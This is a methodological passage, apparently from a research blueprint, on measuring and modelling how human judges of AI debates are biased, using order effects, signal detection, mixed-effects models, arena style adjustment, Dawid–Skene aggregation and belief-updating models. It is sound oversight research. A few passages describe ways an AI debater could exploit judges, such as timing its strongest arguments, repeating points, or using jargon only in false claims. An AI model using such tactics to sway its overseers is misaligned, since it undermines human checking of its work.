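Over all judges, accuracy was 63% when the right side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, it was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the right side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second. The gap is weaker evidence of an order effect than it looks, because it could come from the order, from the second pair of stories being harder, or from both.

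Carro and colleagues ran 200 debates, using each of 100 questions in both speaker orders. With enough judges per debate, the modeller can estimate the effect of order separately from the difficulty of the question. The debaters wrote each turn simultaneously, so the experimenters could swap the order without changing a word. When the second speaker replies to the first, swapping the order requires new speeches with different content.

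### Measuring belief before the debate

A judge's starting belief lets the modeller calculate how far the arguments moved that judge, and in which direction. It also shows whether judges give more weight to arguments they already agree with.

Researchers measuring a judge's prior belief have to ask about the specific claim being debated. Carro and colleagues asked first about the general topic, for instance whether anyone has built supersonic aircraft, and then about the narrower claim in the debate, which in this example concerned US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The two answers agreed only 67% of the time, so inferring the specific belief from the general one would have been wrong about a third of the time.

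Finding judges with the right mix of beliefs can be expensive. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream and 34 with sceptical views on COVID-19. Asking judges for their beliefs before the debate can also affect the result, because someone who has just written down "yes" may feel committed to it. An experimenter can avoid this by having a separate group answer the questions without seeing any debate. Their answers give an estimate of the judges' average starting belief, but the experimenter can't tell from them which individual judges changed their minds.

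### Asking after every turn or only at the end

Before-and-after measurements show that a judge's belief changed but not which argument changed it. If the judge in the battery debate falls from 70% to 40% for "yes", the cause might be the explanation about nickel-cadmium cells in turn two or a confident closing speech in turn six. Asking the judge for a probability after every turn helps narrow down the cause. It also gives more data per debate. Michael and colleagues used the probabilities from all turns to measure in more detail how well their judges' confidence matched their accuracy.

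They also gave judges a reason to report honestly. A judge's score was

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability given to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge really is 70% sure. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88 before the charge for extra rounds, while exaggerating to 90% gives −1.10, because the rare confident mistake is so costly. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score and competed on a leaderboard. By contrast, Liu and colleagues paid a 50-cent bonus for naming the right side, which rewards a correct choice but not an honest statement of confidence.

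Asking more often takes time and may change how judges weigh the order of the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debaters could see the judge's probabilities, so each new argument was partly a response to the judge's last answer. Keeping the probabilities private would make the judges easier to model. Judges also decided when to stop. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped after one round, so there is no record of how they would have reacted to a rebuttal. Fixing the number of rounds gives a sequence of probabilities of the same length for every judge, but it doesn't show when judges think they have heard enough.

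*Can we trust the judge*, an untested proposal on the forum LessWrong, would go further and have judges rate the truth of every claim within a debate. The modeller could then calculate the measure $d'$ from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false claims from a general readiness to believe:

$$d' = z(\text{share of true claims accepted}) - z(\text{share of false claims accepted})$$

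Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a $d'$ of about 1.1, as does a judge who accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The two are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the second is more sceptical. To use this measure, the experimenter needs ground truth for every claim, and the judge has to interrupt their reading many times.

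### One debate per judge or many

In a between-judge design, each person judges one debate and the experimenter compares groups. Liu and colleagues used this design, as did Carro and colleagues, who chose it explicitly to stop one debate from influencing the next. It works well for estimating an average effect but can't show how the effect varies between people. Suppose jargon raises the share of judges who pick the side using it from 50% to 60%. Every judge may have become ten percentage points more likely to pick that side, or one judge in five may always pick the side with jargon while the rest ignore the jargon. With one verdict per judge, the two cases produce the same data.

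A within-judge design has each person judge several debates under different conditions, which shows who is susceptible and who is just more accurate. The two best judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. The design also yields more data per person recruited. Rahman and colleagues got 896 usable sessions of about 11 minutes each from 68 judges, whereas Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 decisions.

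One person's verdicts resemble each other, so those 896 sessions carry less information than sessions with 896 separate judges would. Rahman and colleagues accounted for this by adding a random effect $u_i$ to the log-odds that judge $i$ is correct. It raises or lowers all of that judge's log-odds together, so the model doesn't count one unusually good judge as a dozen independent successes.

Judges also change during an experiment. They get tired, and a judge who meets empty jargon for the third time may start to see through it. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after each debate because they wanted them to improve, but experimenters who want a stable judge should withhold that feedback until the end. Judges would also remember a debate they had already seen, so they can't judge it again with the jargon moved. The experimenter has to use different questions and rotate which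 question is paired with which condition across judges.

A model that has to predict individual judges needs data from several debates per judge. Together, the judges' first debates can also serve as a small between-judge dataset with no carry-over from earlier debates.

### Confidence, reading time and expertise

Confidence ratings can show shifts in belief that don't change the verdict. A judge whose confidence in "no" drops from 90% to 60% after reading an argument still picks "no", even though the argument had a large effect. The wording of the scale affects whether ratings can be treated as probabilities. Rahman and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 100 and classed ratings up to 40 as low. With only two answers to choose from, someone who thought their chosen answer was 40% likely would have picked the other one. These ratings therefore measure how sure people feel, and the modeller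 can't convert them to log-odds. Asking for the probability that answer A is correct avoids the problem.

A modeller also cannot assume that confident judges are accurate. In the detective stories, judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. On Carro and colleagues' science questions, however, confident judges were more accurate than judges overall. Accuracy after the debate was 75% among judges with a confidence of at least 85, compared with 61% overall.

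Reading time helps show whether a judge read the arguments at all. Liu and colleagues dropped 29 of their 400 participants for reading at 400 words a minute or faster. This removes careless answers, but it may also remove the people who rely most on shortcuts, and real training data comes partly from hurried annotators. A short reading time is also ambiguous because, as AISI notes, the best strategy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions. It is safer to keep the fast readers in the dataset, flag them, and run the analysis with and without them.

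Experts may judge differently from novices, so the blueprint recommends recording expertise. Self-ratings are a poor measure of it. People who called themselves very familiar with detective puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported little familiarity. That difference is only just statistically significant and is one of several that Liu and colleagues tested, so it doesn't show that familiarity makes people less accurate. It does suggest measuring skill with a few practice questions instead, although this makes the session longer.

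### Written reasons as evidence

A judge's explanation may be poor evidence of how the judge decided. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had played a part when the experimenters asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an observer would.

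The detective-story judges fit this pattern. After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed biased debating. In debates with a device, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in debates without one. Of 194 written explanations from debates with a device, 162 mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) were more hopeful, arguing in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report accurately on what they are paying attention to, especially if they say it aloud at the time. Reports go wrong when the experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, so they have to infer an answer. On this view, it is better to ask a judge "What are you thinking about now?" halfway through a debate than "Why did you choose B?" afterwards. Thinking aloud slows people down, so it makes sense to use it with a small group alongside the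 main experiment.

The two positions are compatible. A judge can reliably report having thought about the manufacturer's citation, but may not know whether it changed the verdict. Even an accurate report can mislead readers about what caused a verdict. In the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who cited something else. The physical evidence may have led the first group to the culprit, or they may have settled on the culprit for other reasons and then cited the strongest evidence against that suspect. An experimenter could find out by removing the physical evidence from the debate and seeing whether verdicts change.

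Reasons are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses and as an extra outcome for a process model to predict. Collecting and classifying them takes work. A third of the detective-story judges left the optional box for reasons empty, and the two researchers who sorted the answers by main reason initially agreed on only 80% of them.

### A minimum dataset

The smallest dataset that supports both statistical and process models has one row per turn for each judge. Turn 0 records the judge's belief before the debate, so a six-turn debate produces seven rows per judge.

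| Column | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `judge_id` | An anonymous code for the judge |
| `skill` | The judge's score on practice questions |
| `debate_number` | 1 for the judge's first debate, 2 for the second, and so on |
| `question_id` | The question, shared by all versions of the debate about it |
| `debate_id` | The exact version of the debate |
| `correct_side` | A or B; the judge never sees this column |
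| `first_side` | The side that speaks first |
| `turn` | 0 before any argument, then 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| `speaker` | A or B; blank at turn 0 |
| `text` | The exact words the judge read |
| `evidence` | Any excerpt the speaker quoted, with its source |
| `device` | Any presentation feature the experimenter added to this turn, such as jargon |
| `prob_A` | The judge's probability for side A after this turn |
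| `seconds` | Time the judge spent on the turn |
| `verdict` | The side the judge picked; last row only |
| `reason` | The judge's explanation; last row only |

If some randomly chosen judges give a probability only at turn 0 and after the last turn, the modeller can also check whether asking after every turn changes the final answer. For those judges, `prob_A` is blank for the turns in between.

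## Estimating bias with statistical models

The simplest way to analyse such a dataset is to take the last row for each judge and see whether a feature of the debate predicts the verdict. Richer models add terms for the truth, the judge, the question and other features of the text. Every extra term needs more data and adds an assumption that may be false, so it makes sense to start with few terms.

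### A regression with one signed predictor

For a single feature, the modeller can use the regression that Liu and colleagues fitted to their detective-story verdicts, $\text{logit}\,P(\text{judge picks A}) = \alpha + \beta X$, where logit means log-odds and X marks which side has the feature. Using one β for both sides makes good use of a small sample but assumes that the feature helps side B exactly as much as side A.

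What β is worth in percentage points depends on where the judge starts. A β of 0.35 is worth about 8.6 points for an undecided judge, but only 2.7 for one who already has a 90% chance of picking A. Liu and colleagues therefore report an average over the two placements of the device:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)]$$

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. They estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366, so the fitted chance of picking A is 69.3% with the device on A and 52.0% with the device on B. The 8.6 points they report is half the difference between these two percentages.

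### What the detective-story experiment found

Each of the 68 debates had six turns, in which the two sides set out facts from the story, then accused their suspects, then rebutted each other. The openings were the same in every version of a story, and the four devices appeared only in the later turns. The anchoring device tied a side's arguments to the facts in its opening. The fallacy device used one of seven kinds of faulty argument, such as generalising from a single incident. The other two devices were jargon and extra length.

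The preregistered test pooled all four and found a clear effect (p = 0.002). The estimates for single devices are much less certain:

| Device | Judges | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacy | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
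| All four | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 0.002 |

No single device has a statistically significant effect, even before correcting for testing four of them, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the four differ in strength (p = 0.96). The data support a claim about these devices on average, but they don't prove that jargon in particular sways judges.

The raw percentages also give some reason to doubt the symmetry assumption:

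| Who used a device | Judges who picked side A | Fitted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Nobody | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side B | 49.7% | 52.0% |

A device on side B cut side A's share by 21 points, but a device on side A didn't raise it. This difference could be due to chance, because only 72 people judged the plain debates, and a model that fits all three percentages exactly fits better than the signed regression only at about p = 0.05. If the difference is real, the devices mostly helped the side that was otherwise losing, and the 8.6 points would be an average of a large effect and roughly none.

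Side A always spoke first, and it won 71% of the plain debates, where neither side used a device. The paper also found that judges picked the side using the device 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Given that baseline, the difference doesn't show that devices work better for the first speaker.

A randomly chosen piece of jargon would probably have an effect smaller than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues used only rewrites that had already swayed a language model. This is less of a flaw for AI oversight than it would be in a psychology experiment, because an AI trained to win also discards rewrites that don't persuade. But it would select rewrites by their effect on the judges rather than on a language model, and might find stronger ones.

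Recognising a device may help people discount it. Of the 297 judges who saw a device, 88 correctly said afterwards which side had used it, and they had picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). However, the question came after the verdict, and judges who had just voted against a side had a reason to call it biased. The 88 were also no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%). Giving a randomly chosen half of the judges a warning before the debate would be a better test.

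### How many judges a single bias needs

Suppose jargon really does shift undecided judges by 8.6 points. With the jargon on side A, 58.6% of them pick A, and with the jargon on side B, 41.4% do. The number of judges needed in each arm, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, is approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1$ = 0.586 and $p_2$ = 0.414, the required sample is about 130 judges per arm, or 260 for one device. Liu and colleagues had 72 to 76 judges per device. With 37 per arm, the chance of detecting an effect of this size is about one in three, so four non-significant results are unsurprising. Pooling the devices raised the number per arm to nearly 150 and the chance of detection to about 85%.

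Counterbalancing the device greatly reduces the number of judges needed. An experimenter who compared jargon on one side with no jargon would be looking for a difference of 8.6 points instead of 17.2, and would need about 520 judges per arm. Comparing biases with each other takes even more judges. If extra length really shifts verdicts by 11.1 points and fallacies shift them by 7.1, showing that length has the stronger effect would take nearly 1,200 judges in each of four arms.

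Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 37 judges per arm, an estimate has to reach about 11.2 points to be significant, so a device with a true effect of 8.6 points can reach significance only if its effect is overestimated by at least 30%. Gelman warns in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes* that selecting significant results when effects are small and measurements are noisy produces overestimates, often with the wrong sign. A list of "proven" judge biases compiled from many small studies would have this problem. Keeping all four estimates with their intervals is safer.

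### Telling poor discrimination from a readiness to believe

The signed regression measures what a device does to verdicts, and says nothing about how well judges recognise the truth. Signal detection theory describes a judge with two numbers. Sensitivity, the $d'$ from the proposal to have judges rate every claim, measures how well the judge tells true claims from false ones. The criterion measures how much evidence the judge demands before accepting a claim:

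$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{share of true claims accepted}) + z(\text{share of false claims accepted})\,]$$

A negative criterion means that the judge accepts claims readily, and a positive one that the judge is sceptical.

Suppose two judges each assess 100 true and 100 false claims. One accepts 80% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. The other accepts 65% and 35%. Both are right 65% of the time, and their sensitivities are similar, at 0.84 and 0.77. But the first has a criterion of −0.42 and the second a criterion of 0. This difference matters when the AI's mix of true and false claims changes. The first judge's accuracy drops to 53% if nine in ten claims are false and rises to 77% if nine in ten are true, while the second judge's stays at 65% in both cases.

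*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a signal detection model of people taking advice from an AI and reaches the same conclusion, that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. It also finds that a neutral criterion is best when the two are about equally accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI assistance that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because two designs can score the same on both while leading users to demand different amounts of evidence.

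A lenient criterion isn't always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for someone checking an AI's work. In simplified form, the checker should flag a claim when the evidence is at least λ times as likely to come from a false claim as from a true one, where

$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{\text{cost of flagging a true claim}}{\text{cost of missing a false one}}$$

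If nine claims in ten are true, and missing a false claim is as bad as flagging a true one, λ is 9. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.84 would then be right most often by flagging almost nothing. It would be 90% accurate but would catch only about one false claim in 70, making it nearly useless as a check on the AI. If missing a false claim is nine times as bad as flagging a true one, λ falls to 1, and the same judge should flag about two-thirds of the false claims and a third of the true ones. Experimenters who reward judges only for accuracy, on a set of mostly correct answers, may be teaching them to accept almost every claim.

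Sensitivity and criterion can also describe verdicts on whole debates. Judges in Liu and colleagues' study were 63% accurate when the first speaker was right and 41% accurate when the first speaker was wrong, so in the second case they picked the first speaker 59% of the time. Treating "the first speaker is right" as the claim gives a sensitivity of about 0.10 and a criterion of −0.28. Because the speaking order never varied within a story, the judges may have leaned towards the first speaker only because the suspects accused by first speakers looked guiltier. Without that confound, these values would suggest that the judges favoured whoever spoke first and could barely tell who was right.

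The standard formulas assume that the evidence for true claims and the evidence for false claims follow bell curves of equal width, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains in a summary of the theory. This assumption fits badly if half of the false claims are absurd and half are convincing. The formulas can also fail on small samples. A judge who accepts all ten true claims has an acceptance rate of 100%, for which $z$ is infinite. The usual correction adds half a claim to the number accepted and one to the total, giving 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, and a $z$ of 1.69.

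Sensitivity also depends on the claims being judged. If the AI learns to use jargon only in its false claims, and the second judge now accepts 50% of them instead of 35%, the judge's sensitivity halves to 0.39 even though the judge hasn't changed. A $d'$ measured on one AI's claims may therefore be wrong for the next AI.

### Letting judges and questions vary

So far, every judge has had the same susceptibility and every question has been equally easy. A multilevel model, also called a mixed-effects model, relaxes both assumptions. For judge $i$ and question $k$:

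$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{picks A}) = \alpha + u_i + v_k + (\beta + b_i + w_k)\,X_{ik}$$

The term $u_i$ is the judge's own lean towards side A, and $v_k$ is how much stronger side A's case looks on that question. Both are random intercepts, which *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about hateful language, describes as different starting points. The terms $b_i$ and $w_k$ are random slopes, which let the device work better on some judges and some questions than on others. The model assumes that each of the four terms follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates each curve's width.

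These curves stop the modeller from reading too much into a few verdicts. For example, jargon might add 0.35 to the log-odds for the average judge, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between judges. One judge's own verdicts might suggest an effect of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.8. The model combines this noisy figure with its estimates for the other judges and puts this judge's effect at about 0.43. With more verdicts from the same judge, the estimate would move closer to the figure from those verdicts alone.

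In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues used a model with one term for each judge's overall skill and another for their skill in a particular protocol. After this adjustment, judges were still more accurate with human debates than with human consultancies, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0487) and could easily have been non-significant with a slightly different group of judges. Judges differed from each other much more in consultancies with an AI than in the other protocols.

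The terms for questions matter at least as much as the terms for judges, and researchers leave them out more often. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that analyses can be badly biased if they ignore the variation between test items or between participants. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), if the analysis treats the items as the only ones of interest, the false positive rate can climb towards 100% as the number of participants grows, because the extra data make the experimenter more certain of a result that is true only of those items.

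Liu and colleagues' model has no term for the story, so their interval of 2.9 to 14.2 applies to new judges reading the same debates, not to new stories. How much wider the interval should be depends on how much the effect varies between stories, and four stories are too few to estimate that. If the effect's standard deviation between stories were 0.3 in log-odds, using only four stories would add a margin of error of about ±0.48 to a β of 0.37, even with unlimited judges. With 40 stories the margin would be about ±0.10. *Power contours* (2019) makes the general point that the number of items limits the power of such designs however many people take part. With the same 369 judges, 40 stories with about nine judges each would probably have been better, although someone would have had to write and check ten times as many debates.

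Multilevel models need repeated observations, and fitting them can fail when there are too few. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to answer four hard questions each with help from a language model. The questions came from a pool of 192, so each question also had only about four answers. The researchers had planned to include terms for each person and each question, but some of these models did not converge, meaning that the software did not reach a stable solution. Others gave singular fits, which usually means that the estimated variation between people or between questions is zero.

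Recchia and colleagues published simpler regressions alongside the planned ones. In both, people moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, with almost identical effects of 0.59 and 0.60. But the simpler regressions treat four answers from one person as if they came from four people, so they tend to understate the uncertainty. Collecting more answers per person is the best remedy. Where that's impossible, a Bayesian version of the model, with a prior that rules out implausible amounts of variation, at least makes the missing information explicit.

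When judges give ratings instead of choosing a side, the usual equivalent is the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing. For a pass-or-fail rating, it sets the log-odds of a pass equal to the quality of the work, minus the difficulty of the task, minus the severity of the judge. A strict judge's "fail" is therefore weaker evidence of poor work than a lenient judge's. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions assume a judge is equally severe towards everyone and that severity doesn't depend on the order of the ratings. These assumptions fail if a judge is strict only with answers they disagree with, or grows harsher through the afternoon.

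### Ranking AI systems while adjusting for style

Public voting sites compare many AI systems at once. Their rankings usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, and a developer can add style to it in the same way as the device in a debate:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_f \beta_f\,(x_{fA} - x_{fB})\Big)$$

Now $r$ is the strength of each system, $x_f$ is the amount of a feature in its answer, such as the number of words in bold, and $\beta_f$ is how much voters appear to like that feature. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as learning what people would prefer if every system wrote in the same style, and reports that length had the largest influence. Arena has shown its style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *DSArena* (2026), a similar site for data analysis, includes a term for whether an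 answer appeared on the left or the right.

The coefficients are harder to interpret than those from a debate experiment, because nobody assigned the features at random. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest detailed study, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. When bold text was the only feature in the model, an answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the model also included headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when it added length and several measures of language (on a slightly smaller set of votes). An 11% increase in odds would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Long answers tend to contain more headers, lists and bold text, so each feature's coefficient depends on which others the model includes.

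Bias can also remain when the modeller omits a feature. *BA-DPO* (2026), a training method that estimates a separate bias for each annotator, found that correcting for length did not remove the annotators' bias on a second attribute.

Even a stable coefficient doesn't show that voters are biased. Bold text may sway them, or better systems may use bold to organise their answers more clearly. In the second case, adjusting for bold removes part of the quality that the ranking is supposed to measure. Including all of the features in the model moved 36 of the 116 systems by at least ten places. In July 2026, switching on the live site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

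Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether that is an improvement, as anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to win might think, by comparing the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. For 38 systems, the rank correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The results show no sign that adjustment brings a ranking closer to ability, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. Finding out whether bold text sways voters would require an experiment that shows them the same answer with and without it.

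The formula also assumes one coefficient for all voters and occasions. In the French data, the association with bold was 16% for votes after a single exchange and only 3% after a longer conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversation may not be the cause of the difference. The data also have no user identifiers, so the formula can't include a term for individual judges, and a hundred votes from one user are treated as votes from a hundred people. *RSI Arena* estimated a length coefficient of 0.17 from one stage of its voting and 0.39 from another, compared with the 0.25 that Arena published in 2024. The intervals of the two stages overlap, so their coefficients may not differ, but it would be unwise to use a coefficient from one site to correct the votes on another.

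### Estimating error rates without ground truth

To use signal detection, researchers must know which claims are true. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates judges' error rates without that knowledge, from the pattern of agreement between them. It gives each judge a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge says "yes" or "no" when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no". The fitting procedure first estimates the true answers, typically from the majority vote. It then scores every judge against those answers, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

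It may seem odd that this can work at all. A simplified case shows why it does. Three judges answer many yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. Write $x_i = 2p_i - 1$, where $p_i$ is judge $i$'s accuracy, and let $a_{ij}$ be the share of questions on which judges $i$ and $j$ agree. If their errors are independent,

$$2a_{12} - 1 = x_1 x_2 \quad\text{and so}\quad x_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

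Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 56%, and judges 2 and 3 on 54%. Then $x_1^2$ = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so $x_1$ is 0.6 and judge 1 is right 80% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, gives 70% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3.

But $x_1$ could also be −0.6, because judges who are right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often. The modeller can't tell the two cases apart from the data and has to choose one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to panels of LLM judges, follows the usual practice of choosing the version that agrees better with the majority. This is reasonable for most sets of questions, but wrong for a set on which most people hold the same outdated belief, such as questions about draining laptop batteries. On such a set, the model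 will rank the best-informed judges as the worst.

The assumption of independent errors more often causes errors in the estimates. Consider three judges who are all right 60% of the time. Two of them learned about batteries from the same bad guide and agree with each other on 90% of questions, while each agrees with the third on 52%. The formula puts the first two at 95% accuracy and the third at 52%, because it counts agreement that comes from a shared source of error as evidence of skill. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three LLM judges in which assuming independence gives the opposite answer from the correct calculation, even with the right error rate for each judge.

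The basic model also has no term for question difficulty, so a judge who happened to receive the hard questions looks careless. An alternative called GLAD adds a difficulty for each question. However, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD reduces each judge to a single ability and assumes symmetric errors. Unlike a confusion matrix, it therefore can't represent a judge who accepts nearly everything. The Dawid–Skene model also sorts answers into fixed classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is continuous, this causes an error that remains however many items the judges rate.

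A modeller can catch the worst of these failures by mixing in some questions with known answers and fitting the model without those answers. If the model estimates a judge's accuracy at 95% but the judge gets only 30 of 50 such questions right, the model's assumptions don't hold for that panel.

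## Modelling belief change from turn to turn

The statistical models described so far predict the judge's final verdict. A dataset that records the judge's probability after every turn also shows how the judge reached that verdict. This matters because two judges who reach the same verdict can have different weaknesses. An AI can exploit these by saving its best material for the end if the judge overweights the latest speech, or by opening with it if the judge settles early.

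### The Bayesian benchmark

Models of belief updating usually start from a judge who follows Bayes' rule. On the log-odds scale the rule is addition. If $L_t$ is the judge's log-odds for answer A after turn $t$, then

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + e_t \quad\text{where}\quad e_t = \ln\frac{P(\text{turn } t \mid \text{A is right})}{P(\text{turn } t \mid \text{B is right})}$$

The term $e_t$ is the strength of the evidence in turn $t$, given everything the judge has already read. Suppose A is the claim that people should drain laptop batteries, and a turn is only a quarter as likely to appear if A is right as if A is wrong. Its strength is ln(1/4), or −1.39, which lowers a judge's belief in A from 80% to 50%, or from 50% to 20%. If reordering the turns doesn't change their strengths, it doesn't change the final belief either.

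Working out $e_t$ for a real debate is harder because turns overlap, and a repeated point adds almost no new evidence. In the AI debates that Michael and colleagues ran, 35% of the text that debaters quoted from the story repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. A judge who counts each repetition as new evidence will move towards the more repetitive side. If a modeller makes the same mistake, they will think that a judge who rightly ignores repetition is stubborn.

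Debaters also choose what to say. Someone will argue for "yes" whatever the truth is, so the fact that a debater argued for it is no evidence that it is correct. If that debater fails to answer a strong objection, though, the failure may be strong evidence against "yes".

### Two weights

The simplest departure from the benchmark gives the judge a weight $a$ on the previous belief and a weight $b$ on the new evidence:

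$$L_t = a\,L_{t-1} + b\,e_t$$

A Bayesian has $a = b = 1$. The table shows where other judges end up if they start 70% sure of "yes" and read two arguments, each with a strength of 1 in log-odds.

| Judge | $a$ | $b$ | After two "no" arguments | After "no", then "yes" | After "yes", then "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 24% | 70% | 70% |
| Conservatism | 1 | 0.5 | 46% | 70% | 70% |
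| Overreaction | 1 | 1.5 | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Neglect of priors | 0.6 | 1 | 22% | 67% | 48% |
| Overweighting of priors | 1.4 | 1 | 32% | 78% | 89% |

Conservatism means moving too little in response to evidence. It doesn't create order effects, which come only from $a$. Applying the formula $n$ times shows why:

$$L_n = a^n L_0 + b\,(a^{n-1}e_1 + a^{n-2}e_2 + \dots + e_n)$$

When $a$ is below 1, an argument's weight shrinks with each later turn, so the latest arguments count most, which psychologists call recency. When $a$ is above 1, the weight grows instead and the earliest arguments count most, which they call primacy. Small departures from 1 compound over a debate. After six turns, the first argument has 59% of the weight of the last if $a$ is 0.9, and 8% if $a$ is 0.6.

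*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) points out that a person who neglects priors can become less sure of a claim after reading evidence for it. If a judge with $a$ at 0.6 is 90% sure of "yes" and reads a weak supporting argument, worth 0.3, their confidence drops to 83%. A debater who is ahead with such a judge would do better to say nothing than to add a weak point.

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that people underweight both their priors and new information, so both weights are typically below 1. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks where the experimenter can usually calculate the correct answer. Applying these values to judges reading fluent arguments about batteries would be risky, though they are a sensible starting guess.

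### Estimating the weights

In a debate, nobody knows the true strength of an argument. If the modeller gives every argument its own unknown strength, $b$ is not identifiable, because halving $b$ and doubling all the strengths leaves every prediction unchanged.

The weight $a$ is easier to estimate, because judges arrive at the same turn with different beliefs. Suppose one judge is at 70% and another at 30%, a gap of 1.69 in log-odds. If both are Bayesians and find the argument equally strong, their log-odds will move by the same amount and the gap will still be 1.69 after they read it. If the gap shrinks to 1.0, $a$ is about 0.6.

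To estimate $b$, the modeller needs a separate measure of each argument's strength. The modeller could show each argument on its own to other people who start near 50% and record how far their estimates move. But those people may also update too little, so $b$ would compare the judges with that group instead of with a perfect Bayesian.

Noise in the reports can make judges appear to neglect their priors. If random error makes up a fifth of the variation in judges' reported log-odds before a turn, an ordinary regression will estimate $a$ at 0.8 for judges whose true value is 1. The modeller can estimate the noise by asking some judges the same question twice, and then correct for it. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so Recchia and colleagues treated answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%.

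The formula also assumes that the judge's last belief summarises everything they have read. In a working paper, Sarnoff reports that participants instead processed signals in aggregate, which breaks this assumption. To test the assumption, the modeller can add the previous argument's strength, $e_{t-1}$, to the regression. If $e_{t-1}$ still helps predict $L_t$ once $L_{t-1}$ is included, the judge may be going back over earlier arguments, although noise in the reported beliefs can produce the same result.

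### Misreading contrary evidence

A high $a$ describes a judge who clings to a first impression. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, attribute this behaviour to misreading the evidence. In a simple version of their model, one of two answers is right, the judge initially gives each a 50% chance, and each argument points to the right answer with probability $\theta > 1/2$. When an argument contradicts the answer the judge currently favours, the judge has probability $q$ of misreading it as support. The judge doesn't notice the error and applies Bayes' rule to what they think they read.

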